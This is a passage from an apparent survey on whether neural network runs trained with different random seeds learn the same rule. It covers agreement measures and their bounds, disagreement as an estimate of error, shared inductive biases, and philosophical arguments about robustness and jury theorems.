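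The shape of the score distribution gives only indirect evidence of whether runs follow different rules or carry out one rule with different precision. Clusters that remain under a different measure suggest distinct outcomes, but a threshold can also divide runs that share a rule. A single cluster doesn't show that the runs share a rule either. For example, the three-layer networks on question formation form one group, but their scores of about 70% fit neither candidate rule.

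The position of the errors is often more informative, because errors that recur in the same positions suggest that the run has not learned part of the rule. On the task with 16 output bits, a run that had learned 14 of them and guessed the other two would get 93.75% of all bits right on average. It would get the whole output right 25% of the time, because both guesses must be correct. If its errors were instead spread evenly and independently across the bits, that rate would be 0.9375^16, or 36%.

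Errors in one direction can have a different cause. Tartaglini and colleagues trained vision transformers on coloured shapes and tested them on pairs of handwritten characters. Median accuracy was 55.4%, close to guessing. But when the networks were given one "same" pair and one "different" pair, they rated the "same" pair as more alike about 91% of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from a badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different". A reader who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the networks could hardly compare the characters.

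The clearest evidence comes from inputs on which candidate rules give different answers. In the parenthesis task, a run that scores 0% gives the EQUAL-COUNT answer on every test string. A run that followed NESTED but made scattered mistakes would almost never do this. For the same reason, the six-layer networks that scored 0% on question formation are evidence of a different rule.

Zhao and colleagues have no equivalent test for addition, since every 40-digit sum has one correct answer and they don't specify what a limited rule would give instead. But one could test this by adding a 40-digit number made entirely of 1s to one made entirely of 2s. A run that confuses neighbouring columns, a common error in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, should still get this sum right, because the neighbouring digits are the same. A run with no procedure for columns beyond the thirty-fifth should get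 it wrong.

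## Agreement between runs measured apart from accuracy

To find out whether two runs follow the same rule, a researcher can compare their answers input by input. Few seed studies do this; most report the accuracy of each run, and some report only an average. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained small language models on 96 artificial languages, with three runs per language that differed in their starting weights and data order. They gave each run pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The average over all languages and seeds was 88.4%. Readers can't tell from this average whether the three runs for a language failed on the same pairs or on different ones.

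### Limits that accuracy sets on agreement

Suppose two runs, f and g, each answer the same N inputs. Their agreement is

Agr(f, g) = (number of inputs x for which f(x) = g(x)) / N.

With more than two runs, researchers usually average this over all pairs. A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs.

The accuracies of two runs limit how often the runs agree but don't determine it. Suppose the accuracies are a and b and each input has exactly one right answer.

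Two runs must give different answers on any input that only one of them gets right, which limits how often they can agree. If run f has accuracy a and run g has a lower accuracy b, then f is right and g is wrong on at least a − b of the inputs, so the runs can agree on at most 1 − (a − b) of them.

The lower limit comes from inputs that both runs get right. The runs are wrong on 1 − a and 1 − b of the inputs. Even if these errors never overlap, they cover only (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs. On the rest, a share of a + b − 1, both runs are right and therefore agree. If a + b is less than 1, the errors could cover everything and the limit is zero. Together:

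max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ Agr(f, g) ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Two runs that each have 99% accuracy must agree on at least 98% of inputs, so high agreement on inputs from the training distribution is often just a consequence of high accuracy. Two runs that each have 50% accuracy may agree on every input, if they make the same mistakes, or on none, if each is right exactly where the other is wrong.

On a task with only two possible answers, two wrong answers to the same input are always the same. This raises the lower limit on agreement between runs with accuracies a and b to |a + b − 1|. Two runs that each score 10% must therefore agree on at least 80% of inputs. On the parenthesis task of Li and colleagues, any two of the 66 runs with 0% accuracy agree on every test string. If two of Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's runs both had exactly 88.4% accuracy, they could agree on anything from 76.8% to 100% of the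 sentence pairs.

The upper limit on agreement is useful when accuracies are far apart. In the question-forming experiments of McCoy and colleagues, the accuracy of one type of network ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds, so the runs at the two extremes produced the same first word for at most 27% of the withheld questions. For seeds 5740 and 10000 from Weber and colleagues, which scored 97.60% and 0.15% on long inputs, the limit is 2.55%, matching the earlier count of at most 51 identical outputs in 2,000.

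The lower limit assumes that each input has only one right answer, so it doesn't apply to Weber and colleagues' task, where each input has many valid outputs. The upper limit doesn't need this assumption. Both of these runs scored 99.86% on familiar inputs, which would imply agreement of at least 99.72% if each input had one right answer. But in Weber and colleagues' small example, one symbol has 48 valid rewritings, so a two-symbol input has 48 × 48 = 2,304 valid outputs. Two runs could both be right every time and never write the same string.

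### Chance agreement and shared mistakes

Two runs with 90% accuracy will usually agree on more than 80% of inputs even if they have nothing in common except being mostly right. To allow for this, a researcher can subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that a task has K possible answers, that the runs make their errors independently, and that each wrong answer is equally likely. Both runs are right on ab of the inputs and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b). When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer one time in K − 1. The chance level is therefore

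C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (K − 1),

and the corrected agreement is

(Agr − C) / (1 − C).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 if the runs always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Cohen's kappa, used to compare human raters, has the same form but estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label.

Another measure, agreement among errors, is how often two runs give the same answer on the inputs they both get wrong.

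The table compares four hypothetical pairs of runs on 100 inputs, each with five possible answers. Every run has 60% accuracy, so C is 0.36 + 0.16/4 = 0.40 for every pair.

| Pair | Both right | One right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Agreement | Corrected agreement | Agreement among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never overlap | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20% | −0.33 | – |
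| Independent errors | 36 | 48 | 4 | 12 | 40% | 0 | 25% |
| Same inputs are hard | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Same wrong rule | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

All four pairs would look the same in a study that reported only accuracy. Corrected agreement distinguishes most of them, but a value above zero doesn't mean that the runs share a rule. The formula for C treats all inputs as equally difficult. If some inputs are harder for every run, the runs will agree more often than C predicts, even when they guess independently on the hard ones, as in the third row.

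Agreement among errors better distinguishes runs that learned the same rule from runs that find the same inputs difficult. The CFQ results of Keysers and colleagues do not include this measure, and the shared failures they report fit either of the last two rows.

Agreement among errors is more informative when there are more possible answers. If there are only two, runs that are both wrong always agree, so the measure is uninformative. Even a little agreement is remarkable when outputs are long, because a 40-digit sum can be wrong in so many ways that two runs with the same wrong total have very probably made the same mistake for the same reason.

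When accuracy is high, corrected agreement depends on very few inputs. Suppose that two runs each make ten errors on 1,000 inputs with five possible answers. If no errors overlap, the runs agree on 98.0% of inputs and their corrected agreement is about zero. If they instead share five errors, with the same wrong answers, raw agreement rises only to 99.0%, but corrected agreement rises to about 0.50.

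### A hundred runs compared item by item

The fullest comparison of runs on individual items comes from natural language. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 runs of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small added component that chooses the label.

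On 9,815 in-distribution items, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. With three labels and accuracies of 84%, two runs would agree on about 72% of labels by chance, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.75.

All 100 runs were right on 6,526 items and all were wrong on 526. If the runs had made their errors independently, there would almost certainly have been no items of either kind. A run with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 errors, and about a third of these are on items that all the other runs also got wrong.

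The average agreement of 93.1% implies that the runs often gave the same wrong label. Two runs with 84% accuracy can both be right on at most 84% of items. To agree on 93.1%, they must also give the same wrong label on at least 9% of items, which is more than half of each run's errors.

With natural data, however, an answer marked wrong may be right. McCoy and colleagues point to an item in which the first sentence states that 58% of a company's hospital beds lie empty, and the second repeats this but adds "said the report". The item is labeled as if the second sentence follows from the first, although the first mentions no report. None of the 100 runs predicted this label, and they may have been right. Every run also failed on some items with clearer labels, such as one that requires knowing that nodding isn't shaking one's head from side to side.

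The off-distribution test used sentence pairs that a program had generated to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and on pairs like this accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

McCoy and colleagues give only accuracies for this test, but because it has just two possible answers, the limits above considerably narrow the range of possible agreement between runs. The lowest-scoring run was wrong on every pair, so it agreed with the highest-scoring run only on the 33.8% of pairs that both got wrong. Two runs that each scored the mean of 19% must agree on at least 62% of pairs.

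The 100 runs disagreed widely when subject and object swapped places, but on passive sentences they agreed much more and were almost always wrong. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no run got more than 4% of such pairs right, so any two runs agreed on at least 92% of them. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer for both kinds of sentence.

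These figures may overstate the agreement between fully separate runs, because every run started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining as well would produce more variation.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Researchers can measure agreement between runs without knowing the correct answers. If agreement revealed accuracy, they could compare two runs' answers on unlabelled inputs to learn how often the runs were wrong.

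If two runs each have an error rate of ε, no greater than one half, the limits above mean they can disagree on any fraction of inputs from zero to 2ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that image classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed at a rate close to ε. In one experiment with 100 runs per condition, runs that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found that disagreement was also close to the error rate for networks trained on separate sets of examples, but Jiang and colleagues had expected networks with the same training data to disagree much less.

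Disagreement provably equals error, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. The group is calibrated if, for every answer and every share q, the answer is correct on a share q of the inputs for which a share q of the runs give it.

The proof is short when the only possible answers are 0 and 1. Consider the inputs for which 90% of runs answer 0 and 10% answer 1. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an input with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the group of runs is calibrated, 0 is correct for 90% of these inputs, where 10% of runs are wrong, and 1 is correct for the other 10%, where 90% of runs are wrong. The average error is therefore also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. When a fraction q of runs answer 0, both quantities equal 2q(1 − q). Since they are equal for every q, their averages over all inputs are equal too.

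If calibration is only approximate, disagreement and error differ by at most the calibration error, as Jiang and colleagues define it. This bound is loose in practice. With different starting weights, the calibration error was about 0.098, but disagreement and error differed by 0.030.

A calibrated group must always be right when it is unanimous. The BERT runs were not calibrated in this sense, because their disagreement of 6.9% was less than half of their error of about 16%. Using disagreement to estimate error would have put their accuracy at about 93%. Mislabelled items may account for part of the difference. The shared pretrained weights might account for more, but Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement often matched error better in pretrained image networks than in networks trained from scratch.

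Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement equals error on unfamiliar kinds of image. They trained networks on one of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. These exceptions can't be identified from the disagreement rate alone.

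Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new set of inputs, a researcher must know that the runs are calibrated on that set. Checking this requires the correct answers, which would let the researcher measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this caveat in the final version of their paper, though they suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption in-distribution.

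Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration is worst where researchers would most want to rely on it. They trained 25 image classifiers on one dataset and tested them on it and on a broader dataset with the same categories. Calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the runs disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the broader dataset. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal therefore accept that error and disagreement are related in practice, but argue that the calibration measures don't explain why.

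There is a more basic reason not to assume calibration on synthetic tasks with withheld inputs. Suppose two rules, f and g, fit all the training data but give opposite answers on every test input. A share s of the runs learn f and the rest learn g. Two random runs then disagree with probability 2s(1 − s) whichever rule generated the data, but the average error across runs is 1 − s if f generated it and s if g did.

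With s = 0.8, disagreement is 32%, while error is 20% if the labels come from the rule most runs learned and 80% if they come from the other rule, so disagreement can't track error in both cases. The two are equal only if the runs split evenly or every run learns the true rule. If every run learns the false rule, disagreement is zero and error is 100%. The one-layer runs with weight decay on the parenthesis task come very close to this when scored by NESTED.

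Checking calibration on in-distribution inputs doesn't help either, because runs that are all nearly perfect there are well calibrated whichever rule each has learned.

### A wrong rule that many runs prefer

Runs will share an error if their common inductive bias favours a wrong rule. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) describes one such bias precisely enough to predict the wrong answer.

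Their inputs are strings of variables that each equal +1 or −1. Any function of these variables can be written as a sum of terms, each a number times a product of different variables. The degree of a term is the number of variables multiplied together, so 3x₀ has degree 1 and x₀x₁ has degree 2. Among all the functions that fit the training data, Abbe and colleagues look for the one with the least weight on high-degree terms, and there is exactly one such function. They compare functions by the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest degree and moving to lower degrees only to break ties.

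Suppose that the generating rule is x₀x₁ and that training never includes an input with both variables at −1. In every training example at least one variable is +1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0. Multiplying this out gives

1 − x₀ − x₁ + x₀x₁ = 0, or x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1.

On the training data, the product therefore equals a sum with no term of degree 2.

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | Generating rule x₀x₁ | Lowest-degree rule x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
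|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

A run that has learned the lowest-degree rule is correct on the three training inputs but gives −3 instead of +1 on the withheld fourth, so even the sign is wrong. Two such runs agree on all four inputs, although both are wrong on the withheld one.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on this rule with 13 extra variables that had no effect on the answer. The training set contained every string of 15 variables except those with x₀ = x₁ = −1. The networks learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, with a coefficient near zero on x₀x₁. These results are averages over ten repeats, and they don't show whether individual runs gave the same answers.

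A theorem implies that runs will agree for a simpler kind of network, the random features model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with a suitable activation function (the operation each unit applies to its input) and many input variables, a very wide random features model almost certainly learns a function close to the lowest-degree one that fits the training data. Different seeds therefore give different first layers but nearly the same learned function. They also proved results for some linear networks when one variable never changes in training. For transformers, the evidence is experimental.

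The same bias could make runs fail together on longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s in a string as its length, because multiplying by +1 changes nothing. By this measure, the example above is the smallest possible length test, since training strings have at most one −1 and test strings have two. More generally, if the rule is the product of all the variables and every training string has at most r variables equal to −1, some function of degree r or less fits the training data perfectly. A network with this bias will learn that function instead of the product.

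*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for variables that stay at +1 throughout training. The lowest-degree function never uses such a variable, because replacing it with 1 would leave every training answer unchanged and reduce the weight on high-degree terms. If the generating rule depends on that variable, the lowest-degree function is wrong on some inputs where the variable is not +1.

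The bias toward low-degree functions isn't universal. Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates and some other architectures leave more weight on high-degree terms, and that the bias may fade in transformers that read their input in only one direction. If the generating rule is the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, the bias makes every run right.

Failure on every seed does not by itself show that the runs share a wrong rule. The one-layer networks of Zhao and colleagues all failed to count at the greater length, but they could have output different wrong sequences.

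### Repeated samples from one coding model

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) asked three language models to write short programs from written descriptions and found unanimous mistakes when the descriptions left part of the task open. They compared repeated samples from the same trained model, not separately trained runs. Repeated samples can differ because a language model chooses each next word partly at random.

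In one task, the program must return the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models, consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the developers' tests required the largest whole number. The task description allows either reading, so the answer is wrong only relative to what the developers intended.

By default, Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per task and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the test inputs. In one collection of 378 tasks, all ten programs were wrong in the same way on 10% to 11% of tasks with the original descriptions. With ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the descriptions, the share rose to between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Programs also disagreed more on average when the descriptions were flawed,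 so disagreement was a useful warning sign, but agreement didn't mean that the description was clear.

The effect was much smaller when the description included example inputs and outputs. On a collection of competition problems with such examples, removing information from the text barely changed the share of unanimous failures, which was already between 18% and 32% for the three models on the original problems.

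Ten samples from one model share the same weights, so they also share any preference produced by its training run. Ten runs with different seeds might have split between the two readings of "largest value". The study therefore can't show how often separately trained runs would learn the same wrong reading.

Its calculation of how many samples are needed does apply to seeds. If a share p of all possible runs would give a different answer on some input, the probability that ten independent runs include none of them is (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% for p = 26%. So even when ten runs agree, about a quarter of further runs could still disagree. Showing with the same 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would disagree takes about 300 unanimous runs.

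## Whether agreement is evidence that the runs learned the true rule

Someone who trains five networks with different seeds and gets the same answer from all of them might reason as follows:

1. The runs trained separately, and they agree.
2. They would be unlikely to agree unless something common guided them.
3. The common cause is the generating rule.
4. So the agreed answer is true.

Scientists often treat agreement between results as evidence that the results are correct. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist partly because thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave matching results. Philosophers of science call a result robust if diverse methods produce it. According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the hard question is what kind of diversity the methods must have. Five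 runs that differ only by seed are far more alike than Perrin's thirteen measurements.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

Runs usually agree on inputs like those in training simply because they are accurate on them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly notes that raw agreement overstates what two accurate language models have in common.

One remedy is to leave out the questions that both models get right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer and divides by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two runs each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly and make the same mistake on three. They agree on 96 questions, but at least one is wrong on seven, so their agreement by this measure is 3/7, or about 43%.

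Agreement on familiar inputs can't help to choose between rules that fit the training data. For example, a run that followed NESTED and a run that followed EQUAL-COUNT would match on every string like those in training. Only agreement on unfamiliar inputs can be evidence about which rule is true. Runs often disagree on those inputs, which leaves no agreement to use as evidence. But sometimes they do agree, as with the 60 one-layer runs with weight decay that all learned EQUAL-COUNT.

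### What separately trained runs share

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem that seems to support the argument. Suppose a jury must choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each juror has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the jurors decide independently. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury (for odd sizes) and approaches 1.

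If each juror is independently right with probability p = 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A unanimous vote of five is stronger evidence than a majority of five. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and all five jurors choose the same one, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)^5, or about 7.6 to 1 (88%).

All of this depends on the votes being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why votes can be dependent even when the voters don't influence one another. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of reasoning, which makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. Dietrich and List (2004) analyse jurors who all rely on the same body of evidence. The truth affects their votes only through that evidence, so Condorcet's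 independence condition fails.

Runs that differ only by seed never influence one another, but they share the architecture, the training procedure and usually the training data. Even when each seed draws its own examples, the same program generates them, so every training set omits the same kinds of cases.

A small amount of dependence can remove most of the benefit of voting. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters whose error rates all change together when a shared failure occurs. Suppose the shared failure occurs 10% of the time, and each voter errs 10% of the time without it and 90% of the time with it. A single voter is then wrong 18% of the time. If nine voters with that error rate were independent, their majority would be wrong just over 1% of the time. With the shared failure, the majority is wrong about 10% of the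 time, because it fails almost every time the shared failure occurs. Even when all nine agree, they are right only 90% of the time, and adding more voters would not raise that figure.

Once the data, architecture and training procedure are fixed, runs with independently chosen seeds are independent in the sense that each is a separate draw from all the runs that this set-up can produce. But Condorcet's other condition, that voters are right more often than wrong, is then in doubt, because a set-up may lead most of its runs to the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but the other condition less plausible, since some fixed circumstances will be misleading. Training more runs therefore gives a better estimate of what a set-up tends to produce, but no information about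 whether that is correct.

### Explanations other than the true rule

The generating rule affects a run only through the training data. If an experimenter kept the data and changed only the rule's answers on withheld inputs, every seed would produce the same run, and the runs would agree just as often. So the true answers on those inputs can't cause the runs to agree.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, makes a related point about scientific models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment programme will end it. The fact that the programme would work isn't enough to explain the prediction. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for detecting whether it would work, and not just by luck. For neural networks, the corresponding claim is that their inductive bias tends to favour true rules on tasks of this kind. Other evidence,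 such as a record of correct answers on similar gaps in other tasks, might support this claim, but the agreement between runs doesn't.

Without other evidence, a shared bias or a shared gap in the training data explains agreement between runs just as well as their having learned the true rule. For example, if a set-up favours low-degree functions, the runs may agree on one that is wrong on every withheld input.

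Results can look diverse but all depend on one questionable step, a problem that Stegenga and Menon (2017) call "pseudorobustness" in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists observed a structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, with both electron and light microscopes and with several methods of preserving the cells. Most scientists later concluded that preparing the samples had created it. For runs that differ only by seed, the questionable step could be the program that generated the training data.

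A flawed argument from agreement can still have a true conclusion. Stegenga and Menon also discuss experiments from 1944 in which six kinds of test indicated that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, which might have contained traces of protein. The objection was reasonable, because the six results were not independent, but the substance was DNA. Similarly, a shared inductive bias may lead every run to the true rule.

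### Five agreeing runs on one question

A simple calculation shows how much agreement can contribute. Take one question with two possible answers, and suppose that before training there are three possibilities:

- The set-up leads every run to the true answer (probability 0.3).
- The set-up leads every run to the false answer (probability 0.3).
- Each run picks an answer at random (probability 0.4).

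Five runs then give the same answer. Agreement was certain in the first two cases. If the runs pick at random between the two answers, they agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16, since they can agree on either one. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of agreement gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.625, gives updated probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04.

Agreement among all five runs lowers the probability of random picking from 0.4 to 0.04. The agreed answer is true with probability 0.5 (0.48 plus half of 0.04). A single run's answer would also have been true with probability 0.5 (0.3 plus half of 0.4), so the four extra runs did not change this probability.

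The result changes if the set-up makes a true answer more likely than a false one, or less likely. The table shows the probability that the agreed answer is true for different numbers of agreeing runs. Random picking has a starting probability of 0.4 in every row.

| Led to truth | Led to error | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
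| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Agreement between runs makes their answer more credible if the set-up probably leads them to the true rule, and less credible if it probably leads them to a wrong one. It doesn't change the relative odds that all the runs were led to the truth or all to the same error, because runs are certain to agree in both cases. Agreement can rule out chance but not shared error, and five agreeing runs are already enough to rule out most of the possibility of chance.

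Harris gives an example with the same structure. A detective knows that either everyone in a room witnessed a murder or nobody did, and that they have all agreed to give the same answer. After hearing the first answer, the detective learns nothing by asking the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem about majority votes that matches the starting figures in the table. Under certain conditions, the probability that a very large group decides correctly approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. Here that is 0.3 + 0.4/2 = 0.5.

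Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, objects to giving agreement any special weight. One defense of giving it that weight treats two procedures as separate evidence if their results are independent given the truth of the claim. Hudson argues that an experiment and a slight variation of it also meet this condition, so a scientist could build strong support for a claim just by repeating the experiment with trivial changes. The objection applies to agreement between seeds, because a new seed is about as trivial a change as there is.

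However, Stegenga and Menon's stricter version of the condition blocks this conclusion, because it requires the results to be independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. The runs in the example don't meet this condition. With starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, one run gives a particular false answer with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Two independent runs would both give it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The actual probability is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because the set-up may lead both runs to the same false answer.

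Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but a run that picks at random now chooses from 1,000 answers. A single run's answer is true with probability just over 0.3. If a second run gives the same answer, this almost rules out random picking and raises the probability to about 0.5. Agreement from more runs doesn't raise it further, because the runs are still equally likely to share a wrong answer or the true one.

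Hudson discusses a similar case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which several witnesses independently report the same licence number for a taxi. If the plate has six random characters, witnesses who were guessing would almost never agree. But Hudson points out that the driver might have fitted a trick plate with a false number. The witnesses would then all read the plate correctly and agree, but they would be wrong about the taxi's real number.

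### What disagreement proves

If a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement between two runs proves that at least one of them is wrong, which agreement can't prove. An experimenter can draw this conclusion from disagreement without knowing the answer, the rule or anything about the runs' biases.

Disagreement puts a lower limit on the error rate. Two runs that disagree on 30% of sums have an average error rate of at least 15%, since at least one is wrong on each of those sums. If a hundred runs split 60 to 40 on a single question, at least 40 are wrong. Agreement gives no similar limit, since runs that agree on every input may be right about all of them or none.

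The proof doesn't apply to tasks with many valid outputs, such as symbol rewriting. Disagreement also doesn't show which run is wrong, so an experimenter needs a correct answer from another source to find out.

### When the majority is wrong

Settling disagreements between runs by majority vote makes the answer less accurate when most runs are wrong, which is the reverse of the usual use of Condorcet's theorem. Suppose that 30% of the runs from some set-up follow the true rule and the rest follow one false rule. On a question where the two rules differ, a single run is right 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never right.

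Hudson quotes Descartes as writing that a majority of votes doesn't guarantee a truth that is hard to discover, because one person is more likely to find it than many. On the lookup tables of Liška and colleagues, only 0.75% of runs scored above 90%. A set of 100 runs would include at least one such run only about half the time, and the other runs would heavily outnumber it.

The most common answer can still be right when few runs have learned the rule, provided the other runs make different mistakes. If 20% of runs give the correct 40-digit sum and each of the others gives a different wrong one, the correct sum easily wins a vote among the runs. The vote fails when many runs make the same mistake. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) makes the same point about repeated answers from one language model. Voting helps if the model has the right method but sometimes makes errors in applying it, and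 reinforces the error if the model consistently applies the wrong method.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 different models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors, although the weaker models could also have lowered it.

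At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, which is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing independently would include a right answer on 98.7% of questions.

### When agreement is informative

Schupbach's account of robustness helps explain when agreement deserves more weight. A new result supports a hypothesis if a rival explanation of the earlier results predicted that the new attempt would fail. For example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. Observing the same motion in powdered minerals could rule out a living force in pollen as the cause, whereas observing more pollen could not. The two experiments could be otherwise identical, because changing the material tested the rival explanation.

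Training with a new seed tests whether the first run reached its answer by luck, but not whether the architecture favours a false rule or the data lack the relevant examples. To test those other explanations, an experimenter has to change the architecture or the data.

Agreement is also more informative on inputs where the rules that fit the training data are known to give different answers. On the parenthesis task, for example, EQUAL-COUNT gives True for the string `))((())(`, while NESTED and FIRST-SYMBOL give False. On `())(`, only NESTED gives False. If all the runs answer False to both strings, they can't be following EQUAL-COUNT or FIRST-SYMBOL. To find out whether the rule the runs learned is the true one, the experimenter also needs at least one reliable label for a string on which the remaining candidates differ.

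Agreement between runs is also stronger evidence that they learned the true rule if it has been shown that runs in that set-up can disagree. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's transformers memorized the training example in every run, so the hundredth run added almost no evidence to the first.

But even in a set-up that can produce disagreement, runs may agree for reasons other than having learned the true rule. The LSTMs in the same study split between several rules when trained on one example, but nearly all of them learned to double when trained on a longer example that was equally ambiguous.

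A stronger check is to change the generating rule and see whether the agreed answer changes with it. McCoy and colleagues did this with question formation, and two types of network learned whichever rule was supported by the sentences added to the training data. Agreement among those runs is good evidence about the rule behind the data, because a different rule would have produced a different agreed answer. No network can pass this check when both rules produce the same training set.

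Varying the architecture can add much more evidence than running extra seeds. In the example where a set-up leads every run to the truth with probability 0.5, to the same error with probability 0.1, and to random picking with probability 0.4, five agreeing runs make the answer 82% likely to be true. Five more agreeing runs from the same set-up raise this only to 83%. If the five extra runs instead come from a different architecture with the same probabilities but an independent bias, their agreement raises it to 95%.

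This calculation assumes that the causes of error in one architecture are unrelated to those in the other. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known argument from agreement between scientific models requires a kind of independence that is unfeasible. Independence is doubtful here too, because two architectures trained on the same data share any gaps in that data. Drawing a new training sample from the same program fills only the gaps that arose by chance, and the experimenter has to change the program to fill the rest.

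Studies of language models suggest that varying more than the seed helps but leaves many shared errors. These studies compare models from different developers, which probably differ more than runs that share everything but a seed, though their training data may overlap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarizes a comparison of 71 models, in which two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on errors when they shared characteristics, such as the same developer. But it also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although, according to the paper, no known public information connected them directly.

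*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well groups of language models judge which of two answers is better. Groups that mixed leading commercial models with models whose weights are public gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. But according to the paper, the measured correlation between judges can fall while their majority decisions become less reliable, so it uses a small set of questions with trusted answers to decide how to combine the votes.

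Agreement between models can still be useful in practice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can identify correct reasoning better than process reward models, which are networks trained to score each step of a solution. On 198 science questions, all the models on the panel gave the same wrong answer to six. The paper attributes four of these, or 2% of the questions, to real shared errors, such as one involving a convention for reporting a chemical quantity per mole. Such errors are rare but hard to catch, because the models don't disagree on them.

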